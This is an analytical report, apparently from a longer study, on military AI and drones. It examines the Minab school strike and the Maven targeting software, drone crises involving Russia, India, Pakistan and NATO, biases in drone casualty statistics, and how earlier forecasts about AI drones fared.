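The outdated intelligence is the best established of these. The New York Times reported it on 11 March, citing people briefed on the first inquiry. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN later reported from three sources that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. If this is right, the military knew in general that it had a problem with outdated entries, even if nobody at headquarters knew about this school.

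Cuts to civilian-protection staff are also well documented, but their effect on this strike is harder to judge. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). Bloomberg reported that the equivalent team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. One person working a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each of the first day's targets. Ten people would have had seven minutes per target, and could have concentrated on buildings near homes and schools. Such a review might well have been enough here, since the evidence was public.

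The third cause is disputed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and that some Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Both accounts can be accurate, and the gap between them is dangerous, because some staff assumed that the program checked the data while Palantir considered that check someone else's job. This resembles automation bias, except that people trusted the machine to do something it was never built to do.

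In March, by contrast, officials told The New York Times that the mistake was human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's sources also blamed people, arguing that reviewers had little reason to doubt the entry if they did not compare new images with old ones. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but concludes that AI's role is unclear.

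All of these officials have a stake in what gets blamed. Blaming software protects the commanders who bypassed the warnings, and blaming an old database protects a program that the Pentagon decided on 9 March, nine days after the strike, to make permanent.

The school would almost certainly not have been on the target list if its database entry had been corrected, whereas without Maven the same entry would probably still have reached the list, only more slowly. Crootof (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier cases in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. An American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another in 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. AI was not the obvious cause of either. Headlines that say the Pentagon blames AI for Minab therefore overstate the findings they are based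 on.

Maven's speed still matters because it leaves less time to correct a mistake before it is repeated. If 1 per cent of database entries are out of date, a staff that strikes 100 targets a day makes one such error a day and has time to learn from the first. At Maven's pace of 1,000 targets a day, or about 42 an hour, the staff makes ten on the first day, all from the same databases and most of them before anyone has worked out what went wrong. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg, but by then hundreds of other attacks were under way.

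### What the UN and the Pentagon have said

On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the Tomahawk was aimed at the school building. This is compatible with the officials' account, since planners can aim at a building without knowing what it is. The mission made a similar finding about an attack on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 people on the same day as the school strike.

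"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and Gulf News' headline, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, reflects that standard more closely than YAC News's does. The mission also worked without American evidence, as it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

The military may not know what part Maven or Claude played in the Minab strike. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about a 2024 American strike in the Middle East, a spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. If Central Command kept no better records in Iran, even a full inquiry might not establish what the software contributed.

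The Pentagon has put very little on the record. On 7 March Trump told reporters, without evidence, that Iran was responsible for the school strike, according to ProPublica. On 19 May Cooper testified that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, which is the nearest thing to an official admission. Investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the report had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed further investigation, whereas Bloomberg's sources said it had been all but complete for months. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September a Pentagon spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the incident was still under investigation.

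### More software to check the software

Central Command has changed how it reviews targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Officers also use more public information about civilian activity near a target and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

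These changes address the failure at Minab directly, and a program could have found the school's website in seconds. They also make it harder to accept that Maven could never reasonably have been expected to check the data. But the system still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so an error it flags will remain there until a person fixes it. Someone must also review every flag. If the new check flagged one target in ten on a day like 28 February, and each took an hour to resolve, staff would have to work 100 more hours that day. The Civilian Protection Center still had only nine people in July.

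Nobody outside the military has tested how many bad entries the new check misses. That number matters because reviewers who trust the check may look less carefully at the targets it passes.

### A familiar enemy and working networks

American intelligence had studied Iran for decades, which gave planners an unusually complete target list. The White House's total includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Many of these, such as factories and headquarters, do not move. The long study also led to the error at Minab, because lists kept for decades accumulate outdated entries. Against an enemy with more mobile launchers and better camouflage, officers would depend more on Maven's ability to recognise things in live images, which had the worst results in the 2024 figures. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic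 targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front, because they are camouflaged.

Maven also kept its access to data, because Iran could not shoot down the satellites that supplied the pictures or cut the networks that combined 179 or more sources into one map. An enemy that could do so would make Maven's information out of date within hours, even if its databases were well maintained. The map would still show the last known position of every launcher, and a tired officer might not notice how old the information was.

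Iran's air defences were too weak to stop the campaign, so American commanders could have postponed a strike on a doubtful target without losing much. The base at Minab could not be moved, and the United States had chosen the day on which the war began. Commanders in a war between great powers would often lack these advantages.

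## Drone attacks involving nuclear-armed states

Iran had no nuclear weapons in 2026, so American commanders could bomb it without fearing a nuclear reply. Since 2025, drones have struck Russia, India and Pakistan, which do have nuclear weapons, and have flown over the territory of NATO, which has three nuclear-armed members. None of these crises led to nuclear use or to a war between great powers. One explanation is that drones let a government retaliate without risking its own people, which lowers the pressure on both sides to escalate. Another is that luck and outside mediators limited the consequences, even though drones made attacks on sensitive sites more frequent.

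### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian long-range bombers at bases as far as 4,300 km from Ukraine. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU planned the attack for 18 months, smuggled drones and explosives into Russia, and hid 117 FPV drones in wooden cabins that trucks carried towards five bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones took off. The truckload meant for the Ukrainka base, in Russia's Far East, exploded on the way.

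The drones ran ArduPilot, autopilot software that can follow a list of waypoints and exchange data with a distant pilot over a mobile phone network. Pilots, possibly in Ukraine, probably took manual control as the drones neared the aircraft. The SBU says some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", then exploded when they reached a designated target.

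Following a stored route needs no AI, but finding an aircraft in the camera picture and steering into it might. Ukrainian engineers reportedly trained software for this on retired bombers in a museum in Poltava. The SBU's wording suggests that people had picked the targets beforehand, which would make this terminal guidance. It is less likely that the software chose among parked bombers itself, since the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that same month that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets without human help. The SBU's statement omits how many drones switched over and how many of those hit anything, so the operation is weak evidence of how well the AI worked.

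Charles Ferguson, a technology investor writing in the Taipei Times, cites reports that Russian defences stopped about half the drones, mainly by jamming, and argues that Ukraine could have sent a thousand if they had been autonomous. Autonomous drones would not have needed pilots, but a thousand would still have needed more than 40 trucks, at about 23 drones a truck, and each truck would have increased the risk of discovery.

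CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* reported that Ukraine claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft, while The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* gave the claim as 41 damaged or destroyed. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025) relays a much lower estimate that US officials gave Reuters.

| Source | Destroyed | All aircraft hit |
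|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 in some reports | 41 |
| The Insider, from satellite images and drone footage | 15 | Up to 23 |
| Janes, from satellite images and drone footage | 12 | 14, and possibly 8 more |
| US officials, in bne IntelliNews | 10–11 | About 20 |

Outside counts agree fairly well, at 10 to 15 aircraft destroyed. Some of the higher figures come from inaccurate retelling. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* says Janes confirmed at least 22 aircraft as heavily damaged or destroyed, but Janes listed eight of those only as possibly damaged. Janes counted 12 aircraft destroyed, about one for every ten drones, and seven of them were Tu-95MS strategic bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s, Russia's other type of strategic bomber.

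### What Russia's doctrine allowed and what Russia did

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, last updated in 2024, lists five conditions under which the country might use nuclear weapons. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them, and the table compares them with the June attack.

| Condition in the 2024 doctrine | How Spiderweb compares |
|---|---|
| Reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies | Ukraine used none in this attack |
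| An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Ukraine used none |
| An enemy's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure, and its loss would disrupt a nuclear response | The closest match, because the bombers can carry nuclear missiles |
| A conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus | The loss of some aircraft did not |
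| Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border | The drones took off inside Russia |

The 2020 version of Russia's nuclear doctrine set a higher bar for nuclear use in response to a conventional attack, which had to put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. Kristensen and colleagues think the new wording could mean a lower threshold, but say it is unclear whether the Russian military changed its plans.

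On the third condition, the damage was far too small to disrupt a nuclear response. Russia last declared 540 deployed strategic launchers, in 2022, so seven bombers are about 1.3 per cent of the total. The attack did not hit the missiles in silos and submarines, and Russia's bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. Bombers make up only 12 to 13 per cent of Russia's nuclear delivery systems (Starchak, 2025, *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*), so the report that Ukraine had hit a third of those systems cannot be right.

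The fifth condition is a better test of how literally to read the document. Ukraine has since repeatedly sent drones across the border on a massive scale, more than a thousand in one night by Russia's count, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. The doctrine describes when Russia could use them but leaves the decision to the president, so meeting a condition does not automatically lead to their use.

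Russia responded with conventional weapons. Putin told Trump by phone on 4 June that Russia would retaliate, and within two days Russian forces launched a heavy missile and drone attack on Ukraine that included strikes from Tu-160s. Russia had been launching attacks like this for years.

Starchak argues that Russia showed restraint because it had used the bombers for years to launch conventional cruise missiles, first in Syria and then in Ukraine, which made them ordinary military targets. He also argues that Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. He concludes that in a local conventional war such attacks "will not provoke a nuclear response from Moscow". That is a strong claim to base on one operation, but other attacks support it. Ukrainian drones had damaged Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 base in 2022, and probably struck two bases for nuclear-capable Iskander missiles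 in early 2025. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* reports that strikes at Engels-2 put two more Tu-95s out of action.

Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine, which has none, from attacking Russian bombers. According to Starchak, Russia had not built shelters for the bombers partly because its planners assumed that nobody would attack them and risk a nuclear reply.

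### India and Pakistan, 7 to 10 May 2025

A few weeks before Spiderweb, India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with drones. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them Hindu tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the fighting that followed the worst between them since the Kargil war of 1999. The account below mostly follows the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), which checks both sides' claims against videos, debris and satellite images.

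Early on 7 May, India used cruise missiles, glide bombs, guided artillery and drones to strike nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. It avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan then shot down up to four Indian aircraft, though it claimed six.

That night Pakistan began sending drones into northern and western India. StratNews Global's *India-Pakistan drone skirmishes signal new era in regional military rivalry* gives India's count of 300 to 400 drones at 36 locations. Indian press reports described most of the drones as poor quality. They may have been used to clutter radar and probe air defences. Pakistan denied sending any.

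On the morning of 8 May, India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones. It described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity" and claimed to have knocked out a radar in Lahore. Dawn's *Drone warfare escalates Pakistan-India conflict* reports the Pakistani military's claim that it intercepted all 25 Harops, but a spokesman admitted that one attack had injured four soldiers and damaged equipment. Both sides sent more drones overnight, and India said it had destroyed another radar.

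The heaviest exchange came on the night of 9 May. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger attack drones at Indian air bases, with little visible effect. India hit at least 11 sites, using decoy drones, radar-hunting drones and cruise missiles. One of the sites was the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad that the explosions woke people there. The base shares a military compound with the division that does Pakistan's nuclear planning, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. The order of events that night is still unclear.

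Drones caused little of the damage. The Yiha-III, the largest Pakistani drone whose debris investigators identified in India, carries a warhead perhaps a tenth as large as a cruise missile's. Small-arms fire, mortars and artillery along the line dividing Kashmir killed more than 50 people, possibly most of the conflict's dead. But drones made India's later strikes easier, because India could use them to damage Pakistani radars or frighten crews into switching the radars off.

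The Stimson Center's account mentions no use of AI by either side. The Harpy can select its own targets, but that ability predates modern AI. Either side may have used AI in planning or air-defence software, where outsiders would not see it.

### How the fighting stopped

On 8 May the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". By noon the next day in Washington, before the heavy missile exchange, he was on the phone to India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, warning of a dramatic escalation. American officials had received what CNN's sources called alarming intelligence. The Stimson Center considers it possible that Washington had seen a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness, but the intelligence is not described in public reports.

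India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan has made no such promise and aims to deter threats at every level. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* counts this difference among the dangers in a crisis. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. According to Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo*, both governments deny that the authority met.

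By about 8 a.m. in Pakistan, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had spoken to the country's army chief. Pakistan's director of military operations then called his Indian counterpart on a hotline at 9.15 a.m. Indian time (8.45 a.m. in Pakistan) but got no answer. They spoke at 1.15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3.30 p.m. NDTV's *Timeline Of India-Pak 100-Hour Missile, Drone War Over Pahalgam Terror Attack* (2025) credited Trump with the ceasefire that day, while Indian officials later told parliament that it was bilateral. Both accounts may be partly right, since the timetable fits Rubio persuading Pakistan to seek a ceasefire and the two officers then agreeing on it.

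Oneindia's *Here's How India, Pakistan Worked Out Ceasefire Deal* describes Indian forces bringing down Pakistani drones over Kashmir and Gujarat within hours of the ceasefire. India called the drone flights a violation and said its forces were responding, but the ceasefire held.

### Poland and Leipzig

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during a raid on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some down. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, a much milder step than invoking Article 5, the promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Russia denied targeting Poland. Jamming or spoofing can push a drone off course, so an accident was possible, but many European officials suspected a deliberate test because there were so many drones.

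The incident at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany was much harder to explain as an accident. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives struck the wing of a Ukrainian An-124 cargo plane in a failed attack, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Investigators later found a third drone and 50 grams of a suspected explosive beside the airport, and within days other drones had circled Mechernich, which has Europe's only repair base for Patriot air-defence systems.

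Germany took four weeks to name a culprit. In late August, a source told ABC News that American intelligence had tied the drone to Russian military intelligence (*Explosive drone at German airport linked to Russian military intelligence*, 2026). Berlin blamed Russia on 1 September (Höller, *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives*, 2026). Even after that, Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported only that clues "apparently" pointed to a Russian intelligence service. DroneXL mentions a DNA trail to Lithuania, but much of the evidence comes from unnamed intelligence sources.

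The German response was mild for an attempted bombing. Germany decided to close the Russian consulate in Bonn and planned counter-drone units for nine cities. Foreign minister Johann Wadephul had already spoken of "no overreaction", according to a headline linked from *Russischer Geheimdienst soll hinter Anschlagsversuch stecken* (2026). CNA's *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026) reports that he called the attack part of a broader pattern of Russian operations in Europe.

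Neither incident required AI. Long-range drones can fly a stored route, and a person near an airport fence can steer a small drone by hand.

### Do drones lower the pressure or add to it?

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with each rung more violent than the one below. On one view, drones add a low rung. A leader who must respond to an attack can send drones, and if the enemy shoots them down, no pilots are killed or captured, so there is less pressure to retaliate. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

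India and Pakistan partly followed this pattern. For two nights they could retaliate with drones without sending pilots across the border, and India chose its words to signal that it was not escalating. But Pakistan denied sending drones, which weakened the signal. Pakistanis who believed the denials saw India's reply as a new attack, and even those who doubted them might have seen strikes on Lahore and Karachi as out of proportion to raids on smaller Indian towns. The drone exchange also gave India a reason to escalate. An Indian air marshal cited "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones to explain the strikes on air bases. The option of using drones first probably delayed the missile exchange by a day or two, which gave Washington time to act, but it did not prevent the exchange.

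India and Pakistan both limited their targets at first, but each was surprised by some of the other's choices, and by 10 May it was hard to tell whose turn it was to retaliate. Mediation by a government that had wanted to stay out two days earlier seems to have mattered a great deal at that point. Some observers instead give most of the credit to skilful leaders. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* warned soon after the ceasefire that both sides were already claiming to have managed the risks carefully.

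Spiderweb fits the low-rung view badly. Ukraine had few other ways to destroy bombers in Siberia, so it was not choosing drones as a milder alternative. Cheap drones put a nuclear-capable target within its reach, which supports the view that drones invite attacks on sensitive sites. Mediation explains little of Russia's restraint. The small size of the loss and the bombers' conventional role explain it better.

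The incidents in Poland and Germany support both views. With no Russian pilot involved, NATO governments found it easier to respond with consultations and a closed consulate. But the low risk to Russia could also encourage it to try again. Luck also played a part at Leipzig, where the attack failed. If a cargo plane had burned with its crew inside, a policy of "no overreaction" would have been much harder to defend.

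Both views can be right, because one is about the chance that a given crisis turns into a major war and the other is about the number of crises. Suppose that, without drones, two rivals would have one crisis in ten years, with a 4 per cent chance of major war. If drones halve the chance per crisis but lead to three crises, the risk over the ten years rises from 4 to almost 6 per cent.

These cases suggest that drones reduce the pressure to escalate after a single attack but make attacks easier to start. It is unknown which effect is larger, because it is hard to measure how often attacks happen. India's responses to attacks in Kashmir had already grown between 2016 and 2019, before drones played much of a part, and the 2025 fighting also involved cruise and ballistic missiles. In Europe, fear leads to false reports that inflate the count. DroneXL cites a report by the International Institute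 for Strategic Studies that separates documented incidents from phantom ones.

### Few cases, slow decisions

Three episodes without a wider war offer little reassurance. If each had the same independent chance of leading to a wider war, three without one would rule out only chances above 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Adding the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969, the Kargil war and the Indian-Pakistani clash of 2019 lowers that limit to 39 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks the true chance is that high, but that belief rests on judgements about leaders and weapons rather than on the number of episodes.

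Decision-makers also had time to think in all three episodes. India waited 15 days before it struck, and on 10 May 2025 more than six hours passed between the first unanswered hotline call and the ceasefire. Russia's main response to Spiderweb took several days, and Germany took four weeks to blame Russia. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that Cold War proxy wars never became great-power wars partly because rivals had hours to make decisions and could communicate directly. They expect AI to shorten the time available and weaken these safeguards, though they also think it could help with crisis management. The three episodes didn't test this, because people decided when to retaliate. Simulated crises are one of the few ways to study faster decisions.

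Ukraine also could not have followed its attack on the bombers by destroying Russia's missile silos and submarines, and Moscow knew it. But if American drones destroyed Chinese bombers, or the reverse, the victim could not rule out that this was the start of an attack on its whole nuclear force. Its leaders might have to decide how to respond before they knew who had launched the drones. Starchak raised this problem of identifying the attacker after Spiderweb, and Germany took a month to resolve it in peacetime.

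## How the evidence is made, and how earlier forecasts fared

Crises between nuclear-armed states are too rare to support a firm forecast. Drone attacks on the front in Ukraine, by contrast, number in the millions each year, but forecasters see only a small, unrepresentative share of them, mostly through combatants and the people who sell them equipment.

### What footage leaves out

Units choose which strikes outsiders see. Few post footage of a drone losing its signal behind a tree line, because such footage is dull and embarrassing and might show the enemy which jammer works.

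A simple formula shows how much this can distort. If h is the true hit rate, a the share of hits that a unit publishes and b the share of misses, then the hit rate a viewer sees is

v = h·a / (h·a + (1 − h)·b)

Jakub Jajcay's team in the Donbas hit its target in 43 per cent of its sorties. If a team like his published clips of half its hits and one in 50 of its misses, 95 per cent of the clips would show hits. For a team that hit in only 20 per cent of its sorties and published at the same rates, the figure would still be 86 per cent. Clips are therefore good evidence that a weapon can do something, but poor evidence of how often it does.

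The same applies to videos of burning depots deep inside Russia. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports this finding from RUSI, which means that about nine launches in ten leave nothing to film at the target. But the videos also leave out some of the benefit. Russia is firing short-range air-defence missiles faster than it can make them, so a drone that uses up one of those missiles is useful even if it never starts a fire.

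Published success rates can come from sources with an interest in the result. The CSIS hit rates for terminal guidance came from interviews, some of them with manufacturers, and ministries publish figures that help them raise money or morale. Companies rarely advertise products that failed, and armies try to hide the ones that work best, so outsiders hear most about the equipment in between. Mykhailo Fedorov, for example, spoke about Ukraine's tests of self-targeting drones in Crimea only after he had lost his job as defence minister.

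Published findings also go out of date quickly. According to Semafor, a Ukrainian government adviser told CBS that makers can now send a drone to the front, get feedback and deliver an improved version within a week. Think-tank studies take months, so the hit rates they report are often for equipment that soldiers have already replaced.

### Points for filmed kills

Ukraine's government awards points to drone units for strikes they record on video. A unit uploads its footage, officials check it, and the unit spends its points on drones and other equipment in an online market. The number of points depends on the target. During 2025 the government doubled the reward for killing a soldier, from 6 points to 12.

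The scheme probably makes Ukraine's records more reliable, because a unit cannot easily invent a kill that it has to show on film. It also changes what the records contain, because crews have a reason to film everything, to go after whatever earns most and to claim targets that another weapon had already disabled.

Forces News gives Ukraine's monthly count of Russian soldiers hit by drones as 16,262 in July 2025, nearly 25,000 in October and 33,019 in December. Ukraine was flying more drones, so much of the rise may be real. But a higher reward for hitting infantry, or filming more of the hits, would also raise the count, and nobody outside the Ukrainian military can tell how much each contributed.

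A unit earns nothing from a drone attack made without a link to the operator unless a second drone films the result. This gives crews a small incentive to keep a person watching, and makes attacks by drones that choose their own targets less likely to appear in the statistics.

### Where "70 per cent of casualties" comes from

The most quoted number about drones in this war is their share of the killed and wounded. It spread widely after The New York Times published *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky* (2025), which NZ Herald reprinted. In it, Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said drones inflicted about 70 per cent of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties. Commanders said the share reached 80 per cent in some battles.

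US Representative Tom Cole then repeated the claim that drones have caused 70 per cent of casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. Gigafact's *Have 70% of casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war been caused by drones* (2026) traced the figure mainly to statements by Ukrainian officials, not to verified data. The Australian Army Research Centre, by contrast, calls the evidence for the dominance of drones "unambiguous", citing a figure of about 80 per cent of casualties.

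Kostenko has given more than one figure. In Ukrinform's *Kostenko* he said that Ukrainian drones had killed 65 per cent of the Russian soldiers who died on the battlefield and destroyed 75 per cent of Russian equipment. These figures are compatible with his 70 per cent because they count different things, but people who repeat the numbers seldom mention the difference. They also often mix in a RUSI figure that covers only equipment. According to *Engines of war*, an article on recent studies of the war, RUSI attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to tactical drones.

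Euromaidan Press' *Drones caused 96% of Russia's losses in March* gives the highest estimate, a claim by President Zelensky about March 2026. The most useful estimate from outside Ukraine comes from a Latvian intelligence service and is reported in AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026), a repost of a Politico article. Latvia backs Ukraine, and its analysts may have relied partly on Ukrainian totals.

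| Source | What it counts | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|
| Kostenko, in NZ Herald | Killed and wounded on both sides | 70% |
| Kostenko, in Ukrinform | Russian soldiers killed | 65% |
| Kostenko, in Ukrinform | Russian equipment destroyed | 75% |
| RUSI, in *Engines of war* | Russian systems damaged or destroyed | 60–70% |
| Latvian intelligence, in AzVision | Killed and wounded on both sides | 70–80% |
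| Zelensky, in Euromaidan Press | Russians killed or severely wounded in March 2026 | 96% |

Zelensky's figure of 96 per cent is based on 33,988 soldiers hit by drones and 1,363 hit by artillery and everything else. He said there was video of every case. Semafor points out that such a count is biased because drones film their victims and artillery usually doesn't. Suppose drones cause 70 of every 100 casualties, and video exists for 90 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest. The videos would then show 63 drone casualties and 3 others, so drones would appear to cause 95 per cent. Zelensky's figure is therefore compatible with a true share of 70 per cent.

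Surgeons could provide an independent check, but few have published one. *Pattern of blast injuries*, a review of medical research, found only a few studies of injuries in Gaza and Ukraine, with little detail on what kind of explosion caused the injuries. A fragment from a drone-dropped grenade can look much like one from a mortar.

Even a perfect count would need a rule for casualties that more than one weapon helped cause. The New York Times story opens with a mortar round exploding on a Ukrainian armoured vehicle, leaving its crew shaken but not very worried. Drones then arrived and wounded them. Those casualties should be attributed to the drones, but if the mortar had stopped the vehicle first, they should have been attributed partly to the mortar.

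Gigafact cites UN figures attributing 70 per cent of civilian casualties to short-range drones in January 2025 and 34 per cent in April 2026. The UN verifies individual civilian casualties, so its data should be relatively reliable, but such a steep fall is hard to believe when both armies were flying more drones. The earlier figure may cover only areas near the front.

Drones very probably cause more than half of the military casualties in Ukraine, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure. The share also depends on how many casualties other weapons cause. If drones hit 700 soldiers in a month and shells hit 300, the drones' share is 70 per cent. If the artillery then runs short of shells and hits only 150, the drones' share rises to 82 per cent even though they still hit 700. An army with plenty of shells and aircraft could fly the same drones and report a much lower share.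 The share also does not measure the effect of AI, because people flew most of these drones by hand.

### Three earlier previews

Germany and Italy armed one side in the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39, the Soviet Union armed the other, and all three tested tanks and aircraft there. Tanks attacked in small numbers, often without infantry, and anti-tank guns stopped many of them. French and Soviet officers took this as evidence against large independent tank formations, and the Red Army broke up its tank corps in 1939. German officers had watched the same battles and kept their armoured divisions, so the lesson depended heavily on what observers already believed. Those divisions overran France in 1940, and the Soviets began to rebuild their tank corps. The bombing of Guernica and Barcelona strengthened a belief that air raids would quickly break a nation's will, but British and then German cities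 held out under years of bombing.

An essay on the site of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that the war in Ukraine is to the next great-power war what the Spanish Civil War was to the Second World War. Observers of the Spanish war saw most of the new technologies but only glimpses of how they would work together, because both sides were weak and had few modern weapons. Ukraine too has received advanced Western weapons in small numbers, often in older versions.

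The author then argues that the comparison understates the lessons of Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine both have serious arms industries, which the two sides in Spain lacked. A war between the United States and China would open with stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, but neither country could replace these quickly, and both might soon rely on the kinds of weapon now used in Ukraine. On this view, Ukraine is a better guide to the later months of a great-power war than to its first weeks.

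The Iran war supports the point about stocks, since American forces fired roughly half their Patriot interceptors in 39 days. But the argument applies only if a war is not decided in its opening weeks, before the expensive weapons run out, and if both sides can still build and deliver cheap ones.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973. Egyptian infantry with portable guided missiles stopped Israeli tank attacks in the Sinai, and mobile air-defence missiles shot down many Israeli aircraft in the first days. Some commentators declared the tank obsolete. The US Army concluded more carefully that weapons had become so deadly that it had to win the first battle. It built its 1976 field manual around defence, then replaced that doctrine in 1982. In Lebanon that same year, Israel used drones to lure Syrian crews into switching on their radars, then destroyed most of their missile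 batteries in the Bekaa Valley within a day. In 1991, American tanks and aircraft defeated Iraq with few losses. Guided missiles kept growing in importance, as observers in 1973 expected, but armies also learned to counter them.

Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days in autumn 2020. Its Turkish-made Bayraktar drones and Israeli loitering munitions destroyed tanks, guns and air defences, and its defence ministry published the footage almost daily. Many viewers concluded that drones had won the war and that tanks were obsolete. But infantry took the hilltop town of Shusha, whose fall settled the war, and much of the Armenian air defence was old. In Ukraine, Bayraktars hit Russian columns in the first weeks of 2022 but did far less once Russia had organised its air defences. Both armies kept their tanks, though they used them more cautiously. The broader expectation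 that cheap drones would make it dangerous to move in the open was right. FPV quadcopters, which had played little part in Karabakh, contributed most to that danger.

### Forecasts about AI drones, 2023 to 2025

Forecasts about AI drones have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Several expected too much too soon. Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that he saw great potential for fully autonomous attack drones within six months. That August the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline.

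| Forecast | Made in | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov: great potential for fully autonomous attack drones within six months | January 2023 | Claimed tests from about 2024, no known mass production | Years too early |
| Fedorov: Ukraine will soon match Russia's Lancet with machine vision | February 2024 | Demonstrations within weeks, wide use only in 2026 | Right about the technology, early about its use |
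| AEI: drones could navigate by camera at scale in 2025 | By 2025 | Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, which navigate this way, from June to August 2026 | About a year early |
| Institute for the Study of War: an immediate AI drone revolution is premature | June 2025 | Six of seven systems hit moving vehicles in a September 2026 trial | Right for 2025, overtaken in 15 months |
| Zelensky: before long, drones will fight drones and target people with no human involved | September 2025 | Interceptors still need a click; attacks on people are unproven | Partly right so far |

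The main forecast in the Institute for the Study of War's careful June 2025 report was that AI drones would not replace ordinary FPV drones "over the coming months", and they didn't. But the defects that manufacturers had complained of were engineering problems with a large reward for solving them, and readers who took them as lasting limits would have been surprised by 2026.

Some of the report's details now look less accurate. It predicted that early AI drones would specialise in targets such as armoured vehicles or aircraft, but the first mass campaign targeted supply trucks. It also said Russia's progress depended partly on building a shared digital map like Ukraine's Delta. The drones that Russia sent into Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried their recognition software on board and needed no network in flight, so the lack of a shared map may have held Russia back less than the institute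 expected.

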